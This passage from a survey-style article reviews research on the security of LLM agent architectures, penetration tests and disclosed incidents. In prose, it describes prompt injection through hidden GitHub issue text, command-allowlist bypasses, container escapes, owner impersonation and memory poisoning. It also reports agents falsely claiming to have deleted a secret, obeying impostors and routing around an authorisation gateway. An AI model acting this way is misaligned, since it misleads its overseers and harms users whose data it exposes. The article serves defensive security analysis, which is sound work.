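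Another result casts some doubt on the explanation. When Hagag and colleagues gave all the agents a shared history of one another's actions and reasoning, the four-specialist arrangement completed 33% of the harmful web tasks instead of 31%, and refusals after delegation stayed at 2%. The history might have revealed the purpose of the work, but it may not have included the user's original words. A cleaner test would show each specialist the original request and change nothing else.

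### Newer and better-trained models

Hagag and colleagues repeated the web tasks with five other models. The last column gives the highest rate in any of the 13 arrangements.

| Harmful web tasks completed | One agent | Two specialists | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 41% |
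| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 45% |

Good safety training removed most of the effect on completed tasks. GPT-5.4 also completed almost none of the malicious coding requests, at most 1.2% in any arrangement. The paper generally finds that multi-agent systems are more vulnerable than single agents in most configurations, but this result depends on the older and weaker models. For GPT-5.4, the rate was higher than the single agent's in only 12 of the 36 multi-agent comparisons. On the desktop tasks, four arrangements did worse than one agent, four did the same and four did better.

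Architecture still affected GPT-5.4's behavior in a way that completion rates don't show. When its orchestrator gave an executor a detailed plan, the system completed only 3% of the web tasks but took at least one harmful action in 28% of them. The single agent took at least one harmful action in 3%. An unfinished attempt to delete files might still do a lot of damage, although an unfinished fraud may do none. When the orchestrator sent one action at a time, GPT-5.4 refused every harmful request during planning, but it also completed fewer harmless tasks (85.7%, compared with 97.6% for the single agent).

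### Who communicates with whom, and what they remember

The specialists can also communicate in different ways. In a star, they communicate only with the orchestrator. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next in a fixed order, with no orchestrator. In a mesh, any agent can delegate to any other. Hagag and colleagues tested all three with four specialists, and also tested the star and the mesh with shared memory.

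| Harmful tasks completed, GPT-4o | Web | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Star with shared memory | 33.0% | 23.8% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |
| Mesh with shared memory | 8.0% | 15.0% | 18.2% |

The star had the highest rate on web requests and the chain had the highest on coding requests, and both gaps are too large to be due to chance. The coding chain ran from design to programming, review and testing, as engineers often work. Hagag and colleagues suggest that once the first agent has turned a malicious request into a specification, the later agents treat it as ordinary engineering. The chain refused only 8.1% of the coding requests during planning. The mesh refused 78% of the harmful web requests during planning, possibly because each of its agents can see the user's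 goal.

The mesh completed 81.0% of the harmless web tasks. Adding shared memory raised this to 97.6% and barely changed the share of harmful tasks completed. So on the web tasks, a group of four agents with shared memory was at least as safe as a single agent and completed slightly more of the harmless tasks. It did worse than a single agent on the other two benchmarks.

Most of the differences due to memory are small. The increase from 17.5% to 23.8% in the coding star is from 28 to 38 tasks out of 160, and the increase in the desktop mesh is from six tasks to eight. These results don't support a general rule about shared memory, and they cover only attacks by a malicious user. Shared memory might also carry text that an attacker plants in something one agent reads to every other agent, but Hagag and colleagues did not test this.

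### Tools inside the agent or on a separate server

Architectures also differ in where the tools run. In function calling, the agent's own program holds the tool definitions and runs the tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, uses a separate server to run them. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements in 3,250 attack scenarios, with seven models and simulated tools from finance and healthcare. Both arrangements kept their default settings, with no added defences.

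| Attack success rate | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the surrounding software | 88.0% | 57.0% |
| Attacks on the model | 59.0% | 68.3% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.6% |

Gasmi and colleagues attribute the result in the first row to the boundary between the agent and the tool server. With function calling, an attacker who tampers with a call reaches the tools directly, whereas with MCP the attacker also has to compromise the server. The researchers attribute the result in the second row to MCP passing more text to the model, which gives an attacker more places to plant instructions.

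MCP has the lower overall rate, but the overall figures are close to a simple average of the two rows above them, which treats both kinds of attack as equally common. If attacks on the software made up less than about 23% of the total, function calling would have the lower overall rate. Many of the software attacks also require an attacker who can already intercept or alter messages between the agent and its tools. Someone who can only email the user cannot do that, so the second row is more relevant to an email assistant.

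The numbers should be read with caution. In one passage, simple attacks succeed 56% of the time against function calling and 60% against MCP. In another, the rates are 45.3% and 38.7%, which reverses the order. Gasmi and colleagues also report that longer chains of attacks succeed more often, with the rate in one deployment rising from 35% for a single step to 95% for five. But by their definition, each step in a chain can run only if the previous one succeeded, so an extra step should never make success more likely. The longer chains must have begun with stronger attacks or received credit for partial success. Despite these problems, it is still plausible that moving tools to a separate server changes which attacks work.

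### Separating the proposal from the approval

Accountants have long required that different people request and approve a payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this rule to an agent with privileged access to a Windows computer. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate written in ordinary code approves or refuses it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate, its policy and the log are outside the agent's control.

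Each of Jing's tests begins with an action that an agent is assumed to have proposed, so no model's choices affect the result. Jing ran 313 cases against successive versions of the system. They include ordinary work, openly dangerous actions, disguised dangerous actions, attempts to change a file after its approval, and deliberate faults such as a missing policy. The table covers 117 disguised actions, many of which named a protected file in an unusual way.

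| Version | Disguised actions that got through |
|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| Full separation of duties | 30.8% |
| The same, with a check that the approved file has not changed | 30.8% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 disguised actions that had got past everything else. The gate has to recognise a forbidden action from its wording, while the sandbox acts on the file that the command reaches. The check for changed files stopped none of these actions, but with it the system blocked 90.3% of post-approval changes, up from 61.3%. A test that included only disguised actions would not have shown this benefit.

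Only the last two steps in the table change a single mechanism. The earlier versions differ in several respects, including the request format they accept, so the drop from 43.6% to 30.8% cannot be attributed to separation of duties alone.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant commands against the real one, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6%. The similar percentages are a coincidence, because the simulation had predicted none of those five. One of the five exposed a gap in the sandbox, which blocked writing outside the workspace on every drive but blocked deletion only on the workspace's own drive. The strongest evidence for the sandbox is Jing's comparison of 88 commands run with and without it. Removing the sandbox let 45 blocked commands through, and no command took effect only with the sandbox on.

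The system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), although the gate had approved all six. Jing traces the refusals to mismatched settings. The gate's list of permitted locations included the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in a smaller area. Each control worked as configured, but a user would still have found the system broken.

The log also lost 31% of its records when eight processes wrote to it simultaneously. A lock fixed this but made each write about 4.5 times slower. Jing improved the search for the oldest entry, cutting the time it took in a 50,000-line log from about two-thirds of a second to about a quarter of a second.

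Jing's tests found four programming errors that design review had missed. In one, an approval covered the description of an action but not the contents of the file it would run, so an agent could swap the file after approval. Another let an agent use the same approval twice. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks applies to both. A third error made the gate refuse requests it should have considered, which looked like strictness in the overall results.

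### Asking a model to do the gate's job

For comparison, Jing told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged a sample of 150 cases five times. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of the disguised actions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%.

These figures exaggerate the models' failure. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, reasoning that an agent running unattended might approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of its calls, as its instructions required, and a person at the keyboard might have said no. Jing applied the same counting rule to the gate but tested it on a larger set of cases, so the comparison is only approximate.

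The models were also inconsistent. Each model was given each case five times, and all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. The gate returns the same decision for the same action and policy, so an administrator can test a rule once and rely on the result. A single test of a model shows only one of the answers it might give.

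### Taking away what a task does not need

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) tested simpler changes. An agent running GPT-5.1 had five tools, for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, contacting websites and starting a software pipeline. Goel ran the agent ten times in each of four scenarios, then changed the system and repeated the runs. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for instance by using a tool it did not need or exposing a secret.

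| Problem | Change | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a shell for simple file work | Allow only the necessary tools | 4 → 0 | 7 → 6 | +36 seconds |
| A file contains planted instructions | Filter the content | 9 → 5 | 10 → 10 | +54 minutes |
| Commands can read stored credentials | Remove the credentials | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 | +23 seconds |
| A pipeline script leaks secrets | Check the script against a policy | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 | −3.5 minutes |

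Removing the shell and the credentials was bound to work, because the agent could then no longer use the shell or leak the credentials. Filtering content was harder because the filter had to separate malicious instructions from relevant text. It left half the runs unsafe and took by far the most time, because the agent kept trying to work around the missing content.

The experiment had only ten runs on each side, so the filter's improvement from nine unsafe runs to five could easily be luck. The script check's zero unsafe runs out of ten are compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 26%. Goel also used a different change in each scenario, so the results do not show how the filter would perform in an agent without credentials or a shell. The filter might miss just as many instructions in such an agent, but an attacker would have less to exploit.

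### The claim that structure is the dominant variable

Some researchers argue that structure matters more than the model. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, built a pipeline of ten agents that planned, researched, wrote code, reviewed one another's work and produced an answer. They ran it with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and attacked it in four ways:

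| Attack | Condition for success | Success rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in retrieved text | The text passes through at least two agents and none flags it | 61–72% |
| False plans and reviews | The orchestrator accepts them without checking | 79–83% |
| False signals that the task is finished | The agents carry out less than half of the plan | 81–86% |
| An impostor in place of an agent | Other agents accept and pass on its message | 76–78% |

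Bappy and colleagues report that success rates differed by at most 0.07 between models but by 0.25 between attacks. They conclude that structure is "the dominant variable" and that changing the model adds only marginal resistance.

The conclusion does not follow, because the pipeline had the same structure in every run. The difference of 0.25 shows that some attacks succeeded more often than others, but even that is hard to interpret because each attack had its own condition for success. To measure the effect of structure, Bappy and colleagues would have had to change the pipeline, for instance by adding a check on each agent's identity, and repeat the attacks.

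The figures also conflict with the text. The success rates for planted instructions range from 61% to 72%, a difference of 11 percentage points between models. Bappy and colleagues call this the most effective attack, and it did reduce the accuracy of the final answers the most, but its success rate was the lowest of the four. They also make a formal argument that defines an attack's chance of success as the chance that a message violates a boundary the pipeline should have enforced. The formula has no term for the model, and they infer that the model makes no difference. But a model can influence which messages the agents send and accept, so leaving it out of the formula assumes the conclusion.

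A more useful measurement is how often the pipeline recovered the correct answer after a successful attack. It did so at most 22% of the time, even though it included a reviewer, a critic and a final validator, all of them language models. Having agents read one another's work is evidently a poor substitute for checking where a message came from. But the experiment didn't test a version of the pipeline without reviewers, so how much they helped is unknown.

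Hagag and colleagues varied both the structure and the model, which allows the comparison that Bappy and colleagues wanted. On the web tasks, two specialists completed between 1% and 42% of harmful tasks, depending on which of the six models they used. Across the 13 arrangements, GPT-4o completed between 3% and 38%, and GPT-5.4 between 0% and 3%. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the structure for refusing a malicious user. By contrast, Jing's gate gives the same verdict on a given action whichever model proposed it. Whether the model or the structure matters more therefore depends largely on whether the control is inside or outside the model.

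### Testing the same control in different architectures

These experiments show that changing a system's structure can make attacks succeed more or less often. Adding agents does not necessarily make a system safer. Using two specialist agents made GPT-4o far more dangerous on the web, and a chain that included its own reviewer had the highest attack success rate on code. An added component helped most reliably when it removed an ability or checked an action in a way the agent could not influence.

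These experiments provide less evidence about whether a good control can work in a bad structure. Testing that would require putting the same control into several architectures and running the same attacks with the control on and off. Hagag and colleagues in effect did this for refusal training, but they tested no filters, permission rules or monitors. Jing added controls to only one basic design. Pirch and colleagues compared four agent runtimes, but the runtimes differ in many ways at once.

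Costa and colleagues came closest when they added the same label checks to an ordinary agent and to FIDES. The checks were equally strong in both, but with GPT-4o they blocked less useful work in FIDES in three of the four test environments. But label checks run in ordinary code that the model cannot influence, so a filter or monitor that relies on a model's judgement might not transfer as well between architectures.

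## Penetration tests of agents in use

Penetration testers attack products that other people built, with the controls the developers chose, so they can find out why a control that looked sensible failed. In 2025, IBM Research tested two commercial agents whose code is not public. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) reports that they had much the same weaknesses as the open-source agents covered by most earlier research, despite company code reviews and release checks.

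### A coding assistant on GitHub

One of the agents fixes bugs in projects on GitHub. Someone reports a bug as an "issue", and a developer who owns the project tags the issue to start the agent. The agent copies the project to its own server, looks for the faulty code and proposes a fix for the developer to review. It can browse files and run certain terminal commands. On a public project, strangers can open issues, so the agent reads text that an attacker may have written.

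The assistant's developers treated the tag as approval. They told the testers that users who add it are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the user reads the formatted page that GitHub produces from an issue's source text, while the assistant receives the source. GitHub's formatting rules let a writer include source text that does not appear on the page. An owner could read an issue carefully, see only an ordinary bug report and tag it, and the assistant would also receive the attacker's instructions. Closer attention from the user would not have solved this, so it is a different problem from users approving prompts out of habit.

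The owner could also review the proposed fix, but an attacker could influence the fix. When the error described in an issue did not match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. Text in the issue could even lead it to alter its own copy of the project to match an invented error and then base its recommendation on the altered copy. Reviewing the fix also came too late to protect the assistant's server, because the assistant ran commands while working on the problem.

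The terminal tool accepted only commands on a list. The developers had compiled this list from commands the assistant often used in benchmark tests, leaving out those they considered dangerous and banning some options of the rest. However, two utilities on the list, one for editing text and one for finding files, have little-known features that can run other programs. The developers had blocked one of these features but missed another that does nearly the same thing. Commands that matched the permitted list also skipped the check against the forbidden list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

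Good isolation would have left an attacker little to gain from running a command on the server. The assistant ran in a container, which packages a program and is meant to separate it from the host machine. From inside the container, the testers opened a connection to their own computer, which let them issue commands directly without persuading the model each time. The container also had access to internal cloud storage that held copies of other projects using the assistant. Hidden text in one project's bug report could therefore expose the code of other projects. An egress control could have blocked the outgoing connection, and storage credentials limited to one project would have prevented access to the others.

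The existing monitoring flagged none of this. The developers had assumed the company's cloud platform was secure enough because it already hosted their other applications. The platform logged activity and looked for anomalies, but the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address, so they did not look like an intrusion. Unlike an ordinary application, which offers a fixed set of functions, an agent writes new commands in response to what it reads. Eykholt and colleagues compare it to an insider whom an outsider can control.

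Investigators would also have had trouble reconstructing an attack. Developers did not always log the agent's reasoning, its actions and the results it received, partly because large commercial agents spread their work over several machines and services. Ordinary logs recorded the agent's effects on its environment, but companies rarely used them to block actions because they did not want to slow the agent down.

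An attacker could also refine the wording of an injection on their own project before trying it on someone else's, because the assistant was open to the public and posted detailed comments even when an injection failed.

### A platform for building agents

IBM's other target let customers design chatbots, give them tools and publish them. Two of the tools ran Python code on the company's servers by design. The developers imposed few restrictions because they regarded the product as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before putting an agent to serious use. This left the container as the main boundary between a customer's code and the company's systems.

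The model added little protection. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The platform also had a debugging page where customers could run their own tools without involving the model, so even a model that always refused would not have protected the server.

The container placed no limits on outgoing connections and few on the system calls a program could make. It held certificates and the addresses of internal services, which could help an attacker extend an attack. Some files remained after a session ended, so one customer could find another's data.

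Eykholt and colleagues give no success rates, and they chose which two products to write about, so their tests cannot show how common these weaknesses are. The testers also had the coding assistant's source code and a diagram of its infrastructure, although they say that a determined attacker could have worked out similar information from outside. The tests are more useful for explaining what determines how much an attacker gains once the model has complied. On both products, that depended on faults in the container that security engineers would have recognised before language models existed.

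### Sixteen attacks on four runtimes

IBM's testers adapted their methods to each product. Pirch and colleagues ran the same 16 attacks against OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, which makes the results easier to compare. They used the recommended default settings, except that they switched on Nanobot's sandbox, as its documentation advises. All four used the same open-weight model, a version of Qwen3.5. Each had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers restored to the same clean state before every test.

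To judge whether an attack had worked, the researchers used both the agent's replies and a monitor attached to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The monitor recorded events such as file writes and network connections as they happened, and it also followed any helper programs and containers that the agent started. An attack could therefore count as successful even if the agent later undid the change.

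In 11 of the attacks, the attacker was someone allowed to message the agent. In the other five, the attacker worked through a skill, an add-on that contains instructions and sometimes programs. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded at least once in up to three attempts.

| Aim of the attacks | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands or code that nobody approved | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
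| Cross between users, or between skills | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Reach protected files, secrets or settings | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Contact people or websites without limits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Tamper with logs or evade an audit | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 |

OpenClaw failed every test, although its developers had published a formal threat model and some security rules. Pirch and colleagues found large gaps between the documented plans and the code. For example, OpenClaw's security audit searched for one kind of dangerous instruction but recognised only one way of writing it.

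All four runtimes let one user obtain another user's secret and could send messages to people who had never contacted the agent. Nanobot, whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code, blocked every attack on protected files, secrets and settings once its sandbox was on, but the sandbox did not stop one skill from reading another skill's data or rewriting the agent's memory. IronClaw's total is partly due to its smaller set of features, since four attacks targeted features it lacks. Leaving out a feature is an effective protection, but users then have to do without it.

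Ten of the 16 attacks failed against at least one runtime, so a runtime that combined all four sets of protections might stop more than half of them. However, some attacks may have failed for reasons that would not carry over to the combined runtime. Pirch and colleagues likewise argue that developers could improve security by combining mechanisms that already exist in separate products.

### The same attacks with other models

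Pirch and colleagues wanted to test the runtimes and not the model, so they repeated the attacks on two of the runtimes with three other models.

| Successful attacks | OpenClaw, of 16 | IronClaw, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

IronClaw's results hardly changed between models. The attacks it blocked failed with every model, and the attacks it allowed nearly always worked. With GPT-5.5, only one allowed attack failed, an attempt to obtain another user's secret. The model retrieved the secret but redacted it in its reply, so IronClaw still did not prevent the access.

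OpenClaw's results depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5.5, it resisted 11 attacks that worked with Qwen3.5. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks, which describes IronClaw well but understates the difference on OpenClaw.

The two columns don't compare the runtimes fairly, because the researchers reworded some of the attacks on IronClaw when a model refused but left the attacks on OpenClaw largely unchanged to save money. A simple rewording overcame Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal on IronClaw, so a more persistent attacker would probably have done better against OpenClaw than the table suggests.

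### A wrapper around an existing agent

OpenClaw and NemoClaw are the most informative pair because NemoClaw is OpenClaw with controls around it. NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 for people who want OpenClaw's features with less risk. It runs the whole agent inside a container, keeps the agent's settings in a part of the container that the agent cannot change, and withholds credentials from the agent. A separate gateway filters network traffic. NVIDIA did not modify OpenClaw, so comparing the two shows the effect of adding good controls to an architecture that lacks them.

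The wrapper stopped five attacks that had worked on OpenClaw alone. The attacker could no longer rewrite the agent's code, change its settings, read secrets from its environment, collect credentials from the user's files or make it fetch any web address. The remaining attack on protected files, which extracts the agent's standing instructions, still worked. Pirch and colleagues attribute this to a minor mistake in the sandbox that a developer could presumably correct.

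By contrast, the wrapper stopped none of the five attacks that cross between users or between skills, because these attacks take place entirely inside the container and cross no boundary that the wrapper controls. Suppose Ana and Bob share an agent, and Bob asks it for something Ana told it in confidence. The agent needs access to its own files and to the chat service, so it can find Ana's message and send Bob the answer. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) similarly notes that NemoClaw does not separate instructions from data or track information from one tool call to the next, so harm remains possible within the permissions that the sandbox grants.

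The wrapper did not protect the logs either. An attacker could still have the agent erase the record of their conversation, because the agent could write to the place where it kept its logs. Someone investigating the theft of Ana's secret might then find no trace of Bob's request.

Outside controls can therefore work well at the boundary where the developer adds them, even if the program inside is badly structured. NemoClaw would help a lot if an agent has only one user, who installs no skills from strangers and mainly wants to protect the rest of the computer. It would help a company that shares one agent among its staff much less, because the company needs a boundary between users, and OpenClaw has none for a wrapper to strengthen. The company could give each employee a separate wrapped agent, but that changes the architecture.

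IronClaw's developers rewrote the runtime with security as a goal, but it did no better overall than NemoClaw. Of the 12 attacks that applied to IronClaw, 7 succeeded against each system, though not the same 7. IronClaw stopped the attack that hides commands in a file and the one that extracts the agent's instructions, while NemoClaw protected its settings and restricted web addresses. Neither had a boundary between users.

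One pair of systems cannot show how much wrappers help in general. The figure of five attacks out of 16 depends on which attacks the researchers chose, and including more attacks on the host would have made the wrapper look better. The researchers also fixed a setup bug in NemoClaw before testing it and contacted it through a different chat service from the other three systems.

How much a wrapper helps also depends on the model. Pirch and colleagues tested NemoClaw only with Qwen3.5, which cooperated with every attack on OpenClaw. With GPT-5.5, unwrapped OpenClaw resisted all five attacks that the wrapper had stopped, so the same test might have found no benefit from those controls. A user could still want them, because a wrapper blocks the action even if an attacker finds wording that gets the model to comply.

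Another comparison found no overall benefit from NemoClaw with one model. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) tested three runtimes with five models each. With GPT-5.4, 69.7% of attacks succeeded against both OpenClaw and NemoClaw, though different attacks may have succeeded against each. With Claude Opus 4.6, 20.2% succeeded against NemoClaw, the lowest rate of the 15 combinations. The paper also describes fewer protections in NemoClaw than Pirch and colleagues do, perhaps because the versions differed. Still, the GPT-5.4 result is a reason not to assume that every NemoClaw user would see the same gain of five blocked attacks.

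### Four recurring failures

NVIDIA also has a team that attacks agents inside companies. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, draws on six months of the team's tests of agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. When the team exploited an agent, it usually found the same four problems.

The most common weakness was that too many people could use the agent. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network. Any colleague could use such an agent as a confused deputy without planting hidden instructions. The testers could often also extract the credentials and use them elsewhere. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test.

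Many agents also had tools that could run arbitrary code. Developers tried to restrict these tools with lists of permitted commands or with a second model that reviewed each command. But a coding agent has to run tests and install software packages, so a reviewing model tends to approve those commands, even though they can run any code an attacker has placed in the project or package. Removing the command tool was not always enough, because if an agent could write to certain settings files, another program might later run what it had written.

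Some agents had no egress controls. Where a company did restrict outgoing connections, the testers could not take direct control of the agent's environment and had to work through the conversation. Their attacks were slower and less reliable because they had to get past output filters and restart sessions when the model began refusing. This evidence of a control that worked is useful because most penetration tests describe only the ones that failed.

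The last of the four problems was that egress controls did not protect secrets the agent could read. The testers gradually led agents to reveal passwords and access tokens in the chat, a channel the company had to leave open. They recommend keeping long-lived credentials away from the agent and issuing short-lived ones with narrow permissions when a task needs them.

The most common protection the testers found was an instruction telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. They report getting past it on multiple systems, often just by claiming to be an administrator or to be debugging the agent. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control.

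NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or how many it failed to exploit, so "most common" describes only the agents that its team exploited. The company also has a commercial interest in its advice to run agents in a hardened sandbox, because it names its own OpenShell as an option alongside Docker, a widely used system for running containers. OpenShell is the sandbox inside NemoClaw, so the results of Pirch and colleagues give some idea of what it covers. It would help with code execution and outgoing connections, but controlling who may use an agent would require a separate measure.

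### Two weeks of open-ended attacks

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with most of the controls removed. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks improvising ways to break a group of OpenClaw agents running Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, a memory and access to a chat server shared with other people. The agents had unrestricted shell access and could rewrite their own instructions. Each ran on its own virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files.

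The report contains 11 case studies of failures. In one, someone who was not the owner invented an urgent problem and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to that person, and later the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number from an email, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. The model's refusal depended on the wording of the request, whereas a permission rule on the mailbox could have blocked both requests based on who was asking.

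In one test, an agent detected an impersonator in one channel but obeyed him in another. A researcher changed his display name to match the owner's and gave the agent orders in a channel where they had already spoken. The agent noticed that his permanent user ID did not match the owner's and refused. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted him as the owner. It deleted its memory and settings files on his instructions and gave him administrative access. The chat service supplied the same permanent ID in both channels, but no code in the runtime required the agent to check it.

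Another researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in its memory. The document was on an outside website, where the researcher could edit it at any time and so change the agent's instructions without sending it another message. He later added special days with rules for how the agent should behave, and the agent followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

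Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done. One agreed to delete an email containing a secret but had no tool for deleting emails. It erased its own email setup instead and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the owner's mailbox. A monitor that relies on an agent's reports would have recorded a success. This is a good reason to check outcomes in the operating system, as Pirch and colleagues did.

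The virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' own computers, but they could not prevent these failures because the agents were supposed to use the mailbox, the memory and the chat server. As with NemoClaw, the outer boundary did not separate the things inside it from each other.

The agents also resisted several attacks. One refused to forge the sender of an email, however the researcher presented the request. Another rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator tags. A third shared storage with its email server, and its permissions allowed it to alter emails directly. When a researcher urged it to do so, the model's refusal was the only thing protecting the emails.

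Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist and did not try to estimate how often they happen. They did not document every unsuccessful attempt, and several people had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded through a private channel. Because the agents had so few restrictions, the study is better evidence about what happens when a system relies on a model's judgement than about how permission rules or sandboxes fail.

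### A check that the agent never consulted

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) attributes seven of the 11 case studies to failures of identity or authorisation. Two more involve wasted resources, and he places the remaining two outside the scope of access control. His remedy is a gateway on a separate machine. It verifies a cryptographic signature on every user message, then decides whether that user may make the tool call that follows.

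The signature matters when the attacker and the owner are different people. Kodathala rebuilt nine of the cases and applied three kinds of policy. Rules about a tool's arguments, such as which files it may open, blocked four of the nine. Adding verified identity blocked all nine, because the gateway could then refuse a command from a stranger that it would allow from the owner. Identity did not help on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the injected instruction reaches the agent while it is working for the real user. A list of known payees blocked attacks on those tasks, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new.

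These are one author's tests of his own product, and a policy that forbids an action can be expected to block it. His test with two existing agent runtimes was more revealing. He connected the gateway to them but left their built-in tools switched on, and the models used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without ever calling the gateway. The gateway had made no wrong decision, but the runtimes let the models bypass it.

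Kodathala recommends disabling the overlapping tools, blocking every network route except the one through the gateway, and storing credentials only on the gateway's side. An agent that bypassed the gateway would then have nothing to use. NemoClaw did not have this particular problem because it encloses the agent, so outgoing traffic has to pass through its filter.

### Flaws that a patch can fix

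Agents change so quickly that a test can be out of date within weeks. For example, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that the isolation of OpenClaw's own optional sandbox had depended entirely on Docker's default settings. OpenClaw did not check the sandbox's configuration, so a malicious add-on, or an agent able to edit the configuration, could request a container with access to the host computer. The developers fixed this by adding a 208-line component that checks the configuration.

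Pirch and colleagues tested an OpenClaw release from April 2026 and reported their findings to the developers of all four runtimes, so some of their 16 attacks may no longer work. A developer can correct the mistake that exposed NemoClaw's instructions, or extend OpenClaw's audit to recognise more kinds of dangerous code, without redesigning anything.

More settings can also lead to new mistakes. When Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw in February 2026, they found permission lists for the whole system and for each agent, session and tool, with complicated rules about which list takes priority. A user could easily write a policy that permits more than they intended. An automatic audit might miss this error, because the policy would still be valid.

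Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that better engineering could fix from those that come from the basic design of current agents. Putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions would make the display-name trick harder, at least on that chat service. They attribute prompt injection to the basic design. The attacks between users fall between the two groups. A developer could use ordinary operating-system tools to create the separate workspaces that Pirch and colleagues suggest, but would have to divide a runtime that currently gives a single agent access to everyone's data.

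## What incident reports show about failed controls

Many public reports of failed controls come from researchers who found and disclosed a flaw in a product. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven such attacks and records which of five security principles each one violated. The principles are least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance, secure information flow and what the paper calls the "human weak link". Secure information flow requires that data reach only the places the policy allows. The "human weak link" principle requires designers to account for mistakes by users, administrators and developers.

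### Eleven disclosed attacks

The paper's summary table marks secure information flow for all eleven attacks, so the third column below lists only the other principles. The last column shows where the paper's text differs from its summary table.

| Target | Result of the attack | Other principles in the paper's table | The paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Leaked emails and other private data | Least privilege, complete mediation | Agrees |
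| Devin, a coding agent (port tool) | Put the agent's files on the public internet | Least privilege | Agrees |
| Devin (shell and browser tools) | Leaked stored secrets | Least privilege | Agrees |
| Claude Code | Leaked secret keys | Least privilege | Agrees |
| Cursor, a code editor with an agent | Leaked secrets from the project and the user's computer | Least privilege | Adds complete mediation and tamper resistance |
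| ChatGPT's memory feature | Leaked the user's later conversations | Tamper resistance | Adds least privilege |
| Amp, a coding agent | Ran unauthorised code on the developer's machine | Tamper resistance | Agrees |
| DeepSeek's chat platform | Took over a user's account | Complete mediation | Agrees |
| Command-line tools built on language models | Took unwanted actions in the user's terminal | Complete mediation | Agrees |
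| ChatGPT Operator, a browser agent | Leaked personal details from a site where the user was logged in | Human weak link | Does not name the human weak link as a violation |
| Agents that operate a computer's screen | Ran commands supplied by a web page | Least privilege, human weak link | Agrees |

Least privilege failed in six cases according to the table and seven according to the text. The corresponding counts are three and four for complete mediation, two and three for tamper resistance, and two and one for the human weak link.

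In the ChatGPT case, a prompt planted in a document or web page made the Mac app save an attacker's instructions as a "memory", a note the app keeps between conversations. From then on, the app sent everything the user wrote to the attacker's server. This worked because of two faults. Outsiders could write to the app's memory, which it trusted, and the app could contact any server at any time. The text attributes the second fault to a lack of least privilege, but the table has no mark for it.

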